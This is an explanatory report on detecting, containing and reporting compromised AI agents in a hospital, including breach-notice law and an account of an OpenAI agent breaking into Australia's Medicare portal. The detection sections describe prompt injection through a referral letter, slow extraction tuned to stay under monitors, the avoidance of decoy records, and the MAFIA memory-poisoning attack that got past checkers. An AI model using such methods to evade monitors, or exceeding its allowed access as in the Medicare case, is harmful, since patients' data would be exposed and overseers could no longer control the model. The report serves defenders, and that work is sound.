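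HHS has since moved the projected date for final action from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified the revision as a "long-term action" (McDermott, *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027*, 2026). Such dates are only projections (Davis Wright Tremaine, *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes*, 2026). The revision was still pending in late November 2026. By then HHS had issued a separate rule on patients' access to their records, but that rule changes HIPAA's Privacy Rule, not the Security Rule (National Law Review, *United States Department of Health and Human Services Finalizes Major HIPAA Privacy Rule Overhaul*, 2026). For now, a hospital that wants its log to identify the original requester has to require this in its vendor contracts.

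## Detecting extraction in the logs

Once the log names the original requester, a hospital can search it for agents that collect patient data they don't need. These agents are hard to find because the attacker may send only a few well-formed requests, while ordinary hospital work produces many odd-looking ones. The simplest methods are a good place to start because they require few resources and a reviewer can see why each alert went off.

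### Fixed rules

Three rules follow directly from the fields in the log. A program can raise an alert when:

- an agent asks about a patient who has no link to its current task
- a reply contains a field outside the asking agent's role
- an agent asks about more patients in a day than its limit allows

The first rule catches an agent that looks up patients it isn't handling, but not one that asks too much about a patient it is handling. The second catches that, even if the answering agent volunteered the extra data, but it can miss a diagnosis confirmed with a plain "yes". The third catches bulk theft but misses slower theft. An attacker who knows the rules can stay within all three by asking for permitted fields, about patients with an open task, at a normal pace. The rules still help because they greatly reduce how much data that attacker can take.

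Many hospitals already use a different kind of rule to catch staff who snoop. UNC Health's *Auditing Access to Electronic Medical Record* describes software that combines personnel data with the record system's activity reports to find employees who open the charts of co-workers, relatives, neighbours or well-known patients. An agent has no relatives or neighbours, so only the check for well-known patients applies to it.

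These rules also flag a lot of legitimate work, such as a nurse treating a patient who happens to be a neighbour. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Auditing Rules for Electronic Health Record Systems* (2018) analysed 8 million accesses from one week and found that some warning signs occurred more often than theory predicted. Five simple reasons explained 16 to 43 per cent of the high-risk accesses.

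Rules did better in a simulation in *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross-Provider Health Data Exchange* (Hoang, 2026), where they caught all 99 anomalies planted among 500 sessions, and about 85 per cent of their alerts were correct. But Hoang chose both the anomalies and the rules, so the perfect detection is not surprising. The strongest warning sign was a request from the wrong provider outside working hours, though the hour is little help in judging a scheduling agent that works through referral letters overnight.

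### Decoy records

A decoy record describes an invented patient and is placed in the live system. No legitimate task should look it up, so any look-up is suspicious. The idea is much older than AI agents. *PHANTOM* (2026), a system that generates decoys to suit a particular organisation, traces it to the security researcher Spitzner, whose four categories of decoy data included dummy database records.

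Suppose the invented hospital adds 400 decoys to its 400,000 real records, or about one in every thousand. An attacker who picks patients at random has this chance of hitting at least one decoy in *k* look-ups:

1 − 0.999^*k*

The chance of hitting a decoy reaches 50 per cent after 693 look-ups and 95 per cent after about 3,000. An attacker who sends one request a second would probably hit a decoy within 12 minutes, while one who looks up 30 patients a day would take 23 days to reach a 50 per cent chance. An attacker who wants only a particular politician's chart would never hit a decoy.

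The placement of decoys matters more than their number. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) set language-model agents to steal invented records from a test system. In the first runs, the decoys were an outdated interface and a backup file containing a false access key, and an agent could reach the real data without using either. The attacking agent ignored them, read a real key leaked by a debugging page, and exported the records in six calls.

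Ghifiardi then changed the debugging page and ran 60 sessions with a smaller model:

| Debugging page | Sessions with records stolen | Sessions in which the system cut the attacker off |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Offers a false key that raises an alert | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Closing the leak prevented the theft, while the false key only provided an alert that identified the attacker. The rate of 19 in 20 may not carry over to hospitals because the models were small, the bait was a key rather than a patient record, and the instructions told the agents which routes to try.

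The finding about placement probably applies here too. A compromised scheduling agent may choose its victims from the appointment book, but it has a legitimate reason to look up any decoy patient who has an appointment. The hospital could still book the decoy and raise an alert only when an agent asks for something no booking needs, such as the medication list. It could also plant decoys where a search for "similar cases" would find them, and raise an alert only when an agent asks to open the chart.

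Legitimate agents may also use decoys. In a further experiment, Ghifiardi gave an ordinary agent the correct key, but the agent found the false one on the debugging page, used it instead and lost its access. This happened in a single run. Still, people learn to leave strange records alone, while an agent told to be thorough may look them up. A decoy look-up is therefore strong evidence of a problem, but not proof that an attacker is responsible.

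An attacker who expects decoys can avoid them. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites work in which attacking agents skip computers they suspect of being traps. In a hospital, the attacker could stick to patients named in real referral letters, or skip charts with little history. Decoy charts therefore need years of plausible visits and can't contain a field that marks them as false. The hospital also has to keep them out of its bills, statistics and research data, and let only a few people see the list of decoys.

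### Comparing an agent with its past and its peers

A baseline describes what an agent normally does, such as how many patients it asks about in a day, which fields it requests and how often it cancels a booking. Comparing the logs with this baseline can reveal an attacker who stays below every fixed limit, because small daily excesses over the baseline add up.

Suppose an attacker adds *x* patients a day to an agent's normal number, which varies from day to day with a standard deviation of σ. After *n* days, the excess is *nx*, but chance variation in the total has grown only to σ√*n*. If the hospital raises an alert when the excess reaches three times the chance variation, the alert comes after about

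*n* = (3σ / *x*)² days

By then the attacker has asked about *nx* = 9σ² / *x* extra patients. For the invented scheduling agent, with its usual 120 patients a day and an invented σ of 10, the results are:

| Extra patients a day | Days until the alert | Extra patients by then |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 30 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 |
| 5 | 36 | 180 |
| 1 | 900 | 900 |

An attacker that halves its pace gets data on twice as many patients before the alert but takes four times as long. These figures assume that the hospital knows the agent's true average and that the days are independent. A growing clinic or a flu season would break both assumptions.

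A baseline from a period that staff have checked, with a person approving each change to it, is safer than an average recalculated from the most recent month. If an attacker's extra requests begin slowly, they become part of the recalculated average and are harder to detect.

During a flu season, comparing an agent with similar agents works better than comparing it with its own past, because every clinic's scheduling agent gets busier at once. But the invented hospital has only one scheduling agent, so it would need figures from other sites that use the same product. A poisoned update from the supplier would also change every copy on the same day, leaving no healthy one for comparison. Comparing the agent with its own past would show a jump that day, but legitimate updates cause jumps too.

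There is little evidence on how well baselines work in practice. *Enhancing healthcare information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns* notes that researchers have rarely tested such methods on real audit logs, and have not thoroughly examined baselines for each role or how models go out of date. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* also relies on simulated logs, based partly on Norwegian security requirements. Both papers concern staff, and agents may be easier to model because they don't change shifts or take holidays.

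Machine learning can combine many baselines into one score. One method, Isolation Forest, looks for log entries that a few random splits of the data are enough to separate from the rest. In Hoang's simulation, it raised fewer alerts than the fixed rules but missed more of the anomalies. Hoang suggests using the rules to catch more anomalies and the learned score to decide which alerts to review first.

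### Checking whether a look-up has an explanation

Another method is to check whether anything in the hospital's own data explains each look-up. Fabbri and LeFevre (2011) developed it in *Explanation-Based Auditing* for look-ups by staff at the University of Michigan Health System. If Alice has an appointment with Dr. Dave, the appointment explains why he opened her chart. More generally, an explanation is a path through the database that starts at the patient and ends at the person who opened the record.

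One test used a week of real logs, with about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 users to the records of 124,000 patients. Four simple explanations covered 90 per cent of these accesses: the patient's appointment with the user, a visit, a document the user had written, and an earlier access by the same user to the same record.

The last of these accounts for most of that success. The other three explained only about 11 per cent of first accesses, in which a user opens a patient's record for the first time. A main reason was that appointments list the doctor but not the nurses. Fabbri and LeFevre therefore used a program to infer which staff work together, based on the charts they open, so that a colleague's appointment could explain an access. With these groups, the method explained over 94 per cent of all accesses on the last day of the log. Explanations that a program found by searching the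 database, including data on laboratory tests, medications and scans, covered 73 per cent of first accesses that day.

Even 94 per cent leaves a lot to read. If the same share held all week, up to 270,000 accesses would have no explanation.

Broader explanations also cover more accesses that had no legitimate reason. To measure this, Fabbri and LeFevre mixed the real log with an equal number of fake accesses, each pairing a random user with a random patient. With one set of groups, about 93 per cent of the explained accesses were real. When they added the data on tests, medications and scans, this fell to 66 per cent, so about a third of the explained accesses were fake. Random pairs are an easy test, because a curious employee or a compromised agent chooses patients for a reason and may choose some who have a real connection to the department.

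*Explaining accesses to electronic medical records using diagnosis information* (Fabbri and Lefevre, 2013) later added the patient's diagnosis as a possible explanation for an access, again so that compliance officers would have fewer to check by hand.

When an agent opens the chart, an earlier access can no longer count as an explanation, because the chart-summary agent will eventually have opened almost every active chart. The inferred groups also fail, because an agent that shares patients with every department appears to work with all of them. The check therefore has to explain the access by the original requester's connection to the patient, not the agent's.

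Agents can also create the records that explain their own access, which a snooping doctor rarely does. As with tickets, an appointment that the scheduling agent made should count as an explanation only if a referral or a logged telephone call supports it.

Fabbri and LeFevre attribute many of the unexplained accesses to missing data, such as nurses' work that no table recorded. Agents are easier to check than staff in this respect, because a hospital can issue a ticket for every agent's task and so have a written reason for each look-up. This might bring the unexplained share far below 6 per cent and let staff read every unexplained case. Nobody appears to have tested this.

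### Studying the network of messages

The methods so far examine one agent or one look-up at a time. Since 2025, researchers have built detectors that treat the agents as a network and look for unusual patterns in it. *SentinelAgent* (2025) represents a running system as a graph and searches for anomalies in single points, links and whole paths, while a language model oversees the run and can intervene. Path checks suit this attack best and could show, for instance, that the scheduling agent had asked billing and patient messaging about the same person within an hour.

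A detector needs a baseline for normal behaviour, but the network's work keeps changing. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses a summary of the current conversation's theme as the baseline and scores each agent by its distance from that theme. An agent that asks about HIV medication in a conversation about interpreters would score high, but a compromised agent that asks about interpreters for the wrong patients would not.

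Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAIGuard*, check messages before delivery, which could stop a disclosure and not just record it. Their program simulates how a message would spread through the network and tries to reconstruct the resulting state. Because it has learned only from harmless runs, it should reconstruct an unusual state badly. It flags a message when the reconstruction error exceeds

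τ = *m* + *k* × 1.4826 × MAD

where *m* is the median error in harmless runs and MAD is the median distance from it. A hospital that sets a smaller *k* catches more attacks and gets more false alarms.

Shi and colleagues use a pilot test on six agents to argue for monitoring the whole network. An attack through one agent's tool changed no single agent's state by more than 3 per cent, but changed the combined state by 51.78 per cent. This gap depends heavily on how they combined the six states, so it doesn't follow that a network detector is 17 times as sensitive as one that monitors each agent separately.

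Earlier network-based detectors assume that agents take turns in rounds, but in many real systems each agent acts when it has something to do, as it would in a hospital. *When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares detectors under both conditions using F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alerts that are correct, and is 1 for a perfect detector. Network-based detectors scored 0.72 when agents took turns and 0.38 when they did not.

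The paper's own detector, AcMAS, ignores the network and uses the numbers each agent's language model computes as it writes. It averages these numbers over harmless runs, then measures how far the agent's current state points away from that average. It scored 0.94 with turns and 0.93 without. The abstract attributes these scores to stealthy attacks, but the introduction attributes them to a range of attack types. The gap is large under either description.

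A hospital can use this approach only if it can read the model's internal numbers. Suppliers that offer a model only as an online service do not usually expose them, but a hospital that runs an open model on its own machines could try the approach.

Most of these detectors also look for agents whose reasoning an attacker has corrupted. In this attack, the answering agents reason normally, so AcMAS would have to find the fault in the scheduling agent. If a thief with stolen credentials sends the requests from another machine, there is no corrupted model to examine. The network would show only the usual kinds of messages on the usual links.

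### Having a language model read the messages

A language model can check whether a request from one agent to another makes sense, which no fixed rule can do. It may flag a stated reason that doesn't fit the task, or a reply that confirms a diagnosis without naming it. Results from a memory attack called MAFIA suggest that the model also needs to be given more than one message at a time.

*MAFIA* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on EHRAgent, the medical-record agent used in the memory-extraction experiments. EHRAgent reuses stored questions as examples. An attacker with only ordinary user access asks questions that lead the agent to store false examples, so that a later question about one patient returns another patient's data. The attack redirects look-ups and does not extract records, but it has to get past the same kind of checker.

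The checker was a language model that examined each entry separately and decided whether it was an attempt to manipulate the agent. An earlier attack, MINJA, used explicit instructions, while MAFIA presented the swap as a short factual remark about the database. On one pair of patients, the checker flagged 64.4 per cent of MINJA's entries and none of MAFIA's. Over nine pairs, the averages were 68.4 per cent and zero. After the checker had removed the entries it flagged, MAFIA still redirected 75 per cent of the test questions and MINJA redirected 8 per cent.

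Chen and colleagues then tried checkers that knew of the trick. They tested them on the original wording, on seven rewordings, and on 24 legitimate notes recording that a hospital had merged two files:

| Checker | Original wording caught | Rewordings caught | Legitimate merges flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed text pattern | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| General language model | 0% | 1.4% | 12.5% |
| Language model told of the trick | 100% | 100% | 100% |

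The last checker caught every attack because it flagged everything that linked two patients. Rewording its instructions would not prevent the false alarms, since a note about a false merge can look the same as one about a true merge. Telling them apart requires knowing who wrote the note, whether registration staff had merged the files, and what else the same user had written.

Extraction is easier to detect when queries are reviewed as a sequence. MAFIA used 90 questions for each pair of patients, and a reviewer who saw all 90 together would notice that one user kept linking the same two people. Similarly, one request for a patient's clinic and language looks harmless, but 200 such requests look suspicious if none is followed by a visit.

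The evidence for this is still incomplete. Chen and colleagues tested A-MemGuard, a defence that checks whether the examples retrieved for a question agree with each other. It flagged 75.6 per cent of the poisoned examples but also 44.9 per cent of the harmless ones. A-MemGuard compares only the few examples retrieved for one question, and the study did not include a checker that follows what a user does over time.

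*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) comes closer. Its score adds up the estimated leakage over a whole conversation, so it could expose many small disclosures. But the method protects passwords and access keys rather than patient data. It also doesn't cover data that agents pass in the structured fields of a tool call, where many requests between agents would carry a patient's record number.

A hospital could give the reading model a full day of one agent's requests, along with the tickets and what happened to each booking. An attacker who knew this could spread the requests over weeks, so the model would also need a summary of earlier days.

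### Why most alerts are false

As in the leak test, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts if what it looks for is rare. Suppose a hospital group, larger than the invented hospital, has 50 agents that make 50,000 requests a day, 20 of them malicious. The detector catches 95 per cent of the malicious requests, or 19. All these figures are invented.

| False-alarm rate | False alerts a day | Real alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
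|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 19 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 19 | 28% |
| 0.01% | 5 | 19 | 79% |

At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, staff would read about 27 alerts for each real one, and they would probably stop reading carefully after a few weeks. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.01 per cent helps far more than catching one more malicious request in every twenty.

This problem can be hard to see in published results because researchers plant so many attacks. In Hoang's simulation, a fifth of the sessions were anomalies. The rules' precision of 85 per cent implies about 17 false alerts in 401 ordinary sessions, a rate of 4.4 per cent. At 50,000 requests a day, that rate would produce about 2,200 false alerts daily, and fewer than one alert in a hundred would be real.

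F1 scores have the same weakness. A detector that catches 95 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of ordinary requests has an F1 of 0.95 if a fifth of the requests are malicious. If 20 in 50,000 are malicious, the same detector has an F1 of 0.07. A hospital considering a product should ask for its false-alarm rate on a normal day's traffic.

Grouping the alerts by agent and day can make a compromised agent easier to spot. Each of the 50 agents makes 1,000 requests a day, so a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent produces about 10 false alerts per agent. If all 20 malicious requests come from one agent, that agent sets off about 29 alerts that day. False alarms alone rarely produce that many.

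Suppose the hospital group investigates only agents with 22 or more alerts in a day. Honest agents across the whole group would together reach that number about once a month, while the compromised agent would reach it on 99 per cent of such days. Using the same detector, staff would go from reading 519 alerts a day to investigating about one false case a month.

The calculation assumes that false alerts are independent, but they often are not. When a clinic floods and has to move its appointments, its scheduling agent may set off 200 false alerts in a morning. Grouping at least puts these into one case that a person can close in a few minutes. The program has to group alerts by original requester, or it may attribute them all to the chart-summary agent.

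An attacker can respond by sending fewer requests. Two malicious requests a day would add about 2 alerts to the usual 10, too few to notice. Over 30 days, they would add about 57 alerts to an expected 300, more than three times the chance variation of about 17. The program should therefore also count alerts by week and by month. The detection rate for individual requests may be lower than the assumed 95 per cent when extraction is slow, and the increase would then take longer to stand out.

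### One slow extraction, method by method

In the invented hospital, an attacker takes over the scheduling agent through a referral letter. The attacker wants to know which patients attend which clinics, because a blackmailer would pay to learn who attends the HIV or psychiatric clinic.

Each day the agent handles its usual 120 patients correctly. It also books appointments for five others, picked at random, and asks the chart-summary agent for each patient's language and current clinic, the two fields a booking needs. It cancels each of these bookings a minute later. Normally, the agent cancels about one booking a day within minutes of making it. The hospital logs every step but does not yet block requests without a valid ticket.

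| Method | When it would notice |
|---|---|
| Rule on fields | Never, because a booking needs both fields |
| Limit of 150 patients a day | Never, because the agent asks about 125 |
| Explanation check that accepts any booking | Never |
| Explanation check that requires a referral or a logged call | First day |
| 400 decoy records | Even odds after 139 days |
| Baseline for patients a day | About day 36, after 180 patients |
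| Baseline for quick cancellations | First day, with about six instead of one |
| Detector for the message network | Probably never, since the links and topics are normal |
| Language model reading single requests | Probably never |
| Language model reading a day's requests and cancellations | Possibly the first day, but untested |

The two methods that would clearly work on the first day are both cheap, and both use facts from outside the request. One checks whether anyone had asked for the booking, and the other checks whether it was quickly cancelled. But the hospital has to think of counting quick cancellations before the attack, and it could count hundreds of other things. The leak test can suggest what to count, because every attack that succeeds in the test leaves a pattern in its logs.

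An attacker who learned of the count could leave the bookings in place. Some patients would then get reminders for appointments they had never made, and a few would call the hospital. If reception staff passed these calls to the security team, the hospital might learn of the attack within a week or two.

The attacker could also skip the five extra patients and copy only the data that the scheduling agent handles in its normal work. This would still expose the names and clinics of 120 patients a day. No method in the table would detect it, because the agent would make only the requests it was supposed to make. The hospital could detect the theft only as the data left, in the agent's outgoing connections or its messages to other agents.

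## Containing a compromised agent and counting the affected patients

An alert shows only that an agent may be compromised. Staff then have to limit the damage without interrupting care, and find out whose data the attacker obtained. The response has seven steps:

1. Confirm the alert.
2. Cut the agent off, or narrow its access and watch it.
3. Revoke its credentials and any others it obtained.
4. Preserve the logs, prompts and memory.
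5. Inspect every agent that answered it.
6. Clear or restore poisoned memory.
7. Return the agent to service after a retest.

This order follows from how the attack works, not from trials in hospitals.

### Confirming the alert

Suppose the invented hospital gets an alert that its scheduling agent asked about a patient who has no referral. A clerk can look for the referral in a system the agent can't write to, or call the clinic that supposedly sent it, but shouldn't treat the agent's own account as evidence.

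If staff can't explain an alert within 15 minutes, they should narrow the agent's access while they keep checking. In that time, an agent that sends one request a second can ask for data on 900 patients. Staff should also write down when the alert arrived, because a legal deadline may run from that day.

### Cutting the agent off or watching it

Cutting the agent off stops the data loss at once, but also stops the agent's work and may warn the attacker. Alternatively, the hospital could keep the agent running but block its messages to the outside, have a person approve each request, and let other agents return only a language code. Bookings would continue slowly, and staff could see which patients and agents the attacker was interested in.

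If the hospital keeps watching an agent it already suspects, the agent may receive more patient data, which would be hard to justify to the patients. The hospital should therefore cut the agent off immediately if data is leaving the hospital, if the agent can change charts or permissions, or if staff can't block its outgoing connections. Watching makes sense mainly when the alert is doubtful or when stopping the agent would endanger patients.

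Staff should block the compromised agent and any sub-agents at the message relay and the authorization server. They should leave the isolated agent running until someone has copied its working memory, because switching off the machine could erase that memory.

The effect on care depends on which agent is off:

| Agent that is off | What staff do | Main danger to patients |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | Clerks book by telephone from a printed list | An urgent referral waits unread |
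| Triage | Nurses sort new cases | A serious case waits too long |
| Chart summary | Clinicians read the charts themselves | A hurried reader misses an allergy |
| Billing | Claims wait | Little in the short term |
| Patient messaging | Staff read the inbox, and an automatic reply gives a telephone number | Nobody sees a message about chest pain |

If a booking takes a clerk six minutes, the usual 120 bookings take 12 hours of work, so the hospital needs two clerks it can reassign at short notice. It also needs a program other than the scheduling agent to print a list of the next day's appointments every evening, because without the list clerks may not know who is coming.

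### Revoking credentials and preserving evidence

A thief who has copied the agent's credentials to another machine can keep using them after the agent is cut off. Staff therefore have to revoke the agent's own tokens and keys, the tokens that other agents obtained on its behalf, its open tickets, and any password it could have read in a message or file. Some systems accept a signed token until it expires without checking whether the server has revoked it, so they need a separate block. If several agents share one account, revoking it stops all of them. For example, the hospital could lose its triage agent because the scheduling agent was compromised.

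Besides the logs, investigators need the agent's instructions, its memory, the model version, the descriptions of its tools, and the letters it read. Someone should suspend the automatic deletion of stored messages and ask the supplier in writing to keep its own records. The company Asymmetric Security investigated AI agents that had probed 55 websites. It found that activity logs had reportedly been erased or become inaccessible in several cases, according to ICT&health.

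### Inspecting the other agents

The search for affected patients should start from the day the hostile text arrived, which may be weeks before the alert. If staff can't find how the attacker got in, they have to start from the day the hospital installed the agent.

Staff inspect every agent that has received a message from the scheduling agent since then. They read the messages, compare the agent's memory with an older copy, and check which requests it sent afterward. If an agent followed a planted instruction, it is compromised too, and staff have to inspect every agent that answered it. They stop when they find no more compromised agents. An agent that only answered plain questions can stay in service, but its memory may still contain data it retrieved for the attacker.

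### Restoring memory and returning to service

Deleting only the suspicious notes from a poisoned memory is unreliable, because a checker can miss every planted entry, as the MAFIA experiments showed. It is safer to restore a copy from before the attack, or to clear the memory if nobody knows when the attack began. Either choice loses legitimate notes, such as a patient's need for wheelchair transport, and staff have to recover these from charts or by asking patients.

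A restored agent can be compromised again if it rereads the same letter. The hospital should keep the original as evidence, block all agents from reading it, and have a clerk type the clinical details into a new referral. Staff also have to check what the agent wrote elsewhere, such as false appointments or a summary saved in the wrong patient's chart.

Before the agent goes back into service, it should pass the leak test again, on both ordinary bookings and the requests this attacker used. It can then start with a low limit on how many patients it can ask about and a person reviewing its requests. If the compromise came from the supplier's model, a retest gives little assurance, because the test may never include the hidden trigger. In that case the hospital should return to an earlier version or change models.

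### Three counts of affected patients

The number of affected patients can mean the number whose data any agent retrieved because of the attack, the number whose data reached the compromised agent, or the number whose data left the hospital.

Suppose the attacker controls the scheduling agent for one day. It asks the triage agent who could take an earlier appointment, and triage has 700 charts checked but names only 180 patients. It asks the billing agent who owes money at certain clinics, and billing looks up 150 accounts and names 90 patients. Meanwhile the scheduling agent handles its usual 120 bookings. Finally, it sends names and clinics to an outside address in what look like booking confirmations. All the figures are invented:

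| Route | Retrieved | Disclosed to the scheduling agent | Sent outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 700 | 180 | 40 |
| Billing | 150 | 90 | 20 |
| Ordinary bookings | 120 | 120 | 5 |
| Total | 970 | 390 | 65 |
| Patients counted more than once | −70 | −50 | −5 |
| Different patients | 900 | 340 | 60 |

The ordinary bookings belong in the table even though no request about them was suspicious, because the attacker controlled the agent that held the data.

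The record system's log gives the first count, if it records the original requester. The message relay's log gives the second, and the logs of the hospital's outgoing connections and messages give the third. Investigators must also search the log of what agents retrieved from memory, and match patients across all the logs to avoid counting anyone twice.

Missing evidence makes the counts larger. If the network log shows that the scheduling agent sent out an encrypted file but doesn't show the file's contents, the hospital has to assume it contained data on all 340 patients.

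### What the US breach rule asks

The federal rule, *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information* (eCFR), defines a breach as the acquisition, access, use or disclosure of patient data in a way that HIPAA's Privacy Rule doesn't permit and that compromises the data's security or privacy. The rule covers only data that unauthorized people could read. Encrypting the hospital's storage does little against this attack because the answering agent sends its replies in readable form.

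The rule presumes that an impermissible use or disclosure is a breach. To overcome the presumption, the hospital has to demonstrate a low probability that the data has been compromised, using a risk assessment that considers at least four factors:

- the nature and extent of the data, including how easily someone could identify the patients
- the unauthorized person who used or received it
- whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it
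- how far the hospital has reduced the risk

If the presumption stands, the hospital must notify each person whose data it reasonably believes was "accessed, acquired, used, or disclosed" as a result of the breach. Because "accessed" is a broad word, this duty isn't limited to the 60 patients whose data left the hospital. The hospital should start from all 900 and exclude patients only where it can document a low risk.

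The hospital clearly has to tell the 60 patients whose names and clinics an unknown attacker has. Its case for excluding patients is strongest for the 560 whose data was retrieved but never reached the scheduling agent, because only uncompromised agents handled that data and staff can clear it from those agents' memory. Whether the hospital has to tell the other 280 depends on whether disclosure to its own agent counts.

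The total also determines whom else the hospital must notify, and when. If a breach affects 500 people or more, the hospital must notify HHS at the same time as the patients, and if it affects more than 500 residents of one state, it must also notify prominent media there. For a smaller breach, it can report to HHS up to 60 days after the end of the calendar year. Reducing the count from 900 to 340 would spare the hospital a press notice, which gives it a reason to prefer the lower number. But the hospital bears the burden of proof, so it needs logs that justify excluding each patient.

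A hospital must notify patients "without unreasonable delay" and no later than 60 calendar days after discovery, so one that has all the information it needs on day 10 shouldn't wait until day 59. The rule allows more than one mailing as information becomes available. It also allows telephone calls in addition to letters if misuse may be imminent, for example if a blackmailer has a list of patients at an HIV clinic.

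A breach counts as discovered on the first day the hospital knew of it, or would have known by exercising reasonable diligence. If an alert goes off on 1 March and nobody reads it until 20 March, a regulator could argue that the 60 days end on 30 April, not 19 May. A hospital that receives hundreds of false alerts can't investigate each one the same day, but a written rule for which alerts staff examine first would help it show diligence.

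When a supplier discovers the breach, the hospital's deadline depends on whether the supplier is its legal agent (not an AI agent), because the regulation counts a legal agent's knowledge as the hospital's own. A 2017 DataBreaches post, *and in no case later than 60 calendar days after discovery*, explains that the hospital's 60 days start when the supplier discovers the breach if the supplier is its legal agent, and otherwise when the supplier notifies the hospital. The supplier may itself take up to 60 days to notify the hospital. If it is a legal agent, the hospital's time could run out before it hears of the breach. If it is not, patients could wait 120 days. A contract can require the supplier to report within a day.

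Hospitals often want to finish the investigation before they notify patients. Security Boulevard's *Health Entities and Ransomware* (2026) describes organisations that wait for a final forensic report and a fully checked list of patients, and argues that HIPAA doesn't let them delay notice beyond 60 days. Its example is Assured Imaging, which reached a $375,000 settlement with HHS in a ransomware case that included late notice to patients.

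### Whether disclosure to a hospital's own agent is a breach

The regulation does not mention AI agents, so it does not settle whether the hospital must tell the 280 patients whose data reached the scheduling agent but did not leave the hospital.

The hospital could argue that it disclosed nothing, because HIPAA generally uses "disclosure" for releasing data outside the organisation that holds it, and both agents belong to the hospital. It could also compare the message to a chart e-mailed to the wrong nurse, who deletes it. The breach rule excludes an inadvertent disclosure between two people at the same organisation who are both authorized to access patient data, as long as no further improper use or disclosure follows.

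But the definition of a breach also covers impermissible use, and sharing data within an organisation is a use. The exclusion also fits poorly, because it describes authorized people rather than software under an outsider's control, and because an attacker who gets the triage agent to name 180 patients is acting deliberately.

HHS's position on ransomware supports this side. According to Ropes & Gray's *HHS Issues New Guidance on Ransomware* (2016), the department considers data encrypted by ransomware to be acquired, even if the attacker never reads it, because unauthorized individuals "have taken possession or control of the information". Similarly, someone who steers the scheduling agent arguably controls whatever data it holds. The comparison is weaker if the agent followed a single planted instruction and no attacker could see or direct what happened next.

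The second position seems the stronger starting point because of the presumption. The hospital might overcome the presumption for the 280 if it has a complete record of outgoing traffic and can show that the attacker had no other way to read the agent's memory. If the attacker stole the agent's credentials or the outgoing log has gaps, the hospital should notify all 340. If a supplier runs the scheduling agent on its own machines, the hospital can't argue that the data never left.

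### The 72-hour notice in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has a much shorter deadline, but it applies to notifying the data protection authority, not patients. An organisation must notify the authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk to patients is high, the organisation must also tell them without undue delay, but the GDPR sets no fixed number of days for this.

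| | HIPAA | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| First fixed deadline | 60 days, to patients | 72 hours, to the authority |
| The clock starts | When the organisation knew or should have known | When it becomes aware |
| Reason not to notify | Low probability that the data was compromised | Risk to people is unlikely |

A European hospital would have to report the breach before it had finished counting the affected patients. The GDPR lets organisations supply information in phases, so the hospital could first report that up to 900 patients may be affected and correct the figure later. The GDPR's definition of a breach explicitly includes the loss or alteration of personal data, so the hospital might also have to report an agent that deleted appointments or changed a chart without sending any data out.

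In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notice to the authority only for high-risk breaches. Hospitals should check which version applies to them.

### Late notice in the Medicare portal case

OpenAI's break-in at Australia's Medicare statistics portal shows how delays add up between an incident and a warning. The break-in is not known to have reached any patient records, so it wouldn't by itself have triggered either deadline. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of e-mails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November.

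The agent entered the portal on 19 June Australian time (18 June in the United States). OpenAI's security team had documented the incident internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. OpenAI e-mailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. Detection took 54 days, and notification another 29. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts". If patient data had been involved, 29 days would have been within HIPAA's outer limit, but might have breached its requirement to notify without unreasonable delay. It would also have far exceeded the European limit of 72 hours.

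The agency then lost more time. Staff checked the public mailbox once a day and first saw the e-mail almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the e-mail arrived. The ANAO, Australia's national audit office, had earlier found Services Australia's procedures for responding to cyber incidents only partly effective. A hospital can avoid part of this delay by giving its suppliers a contact who answers at night and testing that contact with a practice warning.

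Accounts of what the agent obtained still differ. OpenAI's e-mail said that the agent had read parts of program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file, but that there was no evidence it had accessed personal information or credentials. ICT&health, citing press reports based on OpenAI's disclosures, includes login credentials among the material retrieved. The public can't check which account is right because the government has not published its full review, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Either way, Services Australia would be prudent to replace any credentials stored on that server.

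On 10 November the government released the review's 18 recommendations and accepted them all. The prime minister's announcement included mandatory reporting of AI incidents, but the recommendation, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), is only to "consider" a mandatory, time-bound duty. The government also plans a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to notify it "rapidly", but hasn't said how many hours that means.

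OpenAI has since reported another incident much faster. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in October that the company now monitors its models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected internet use. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports that Kwon said this monitoring allowed OpenAI to warn the state of New South Wales about another improper access within 48 hours.
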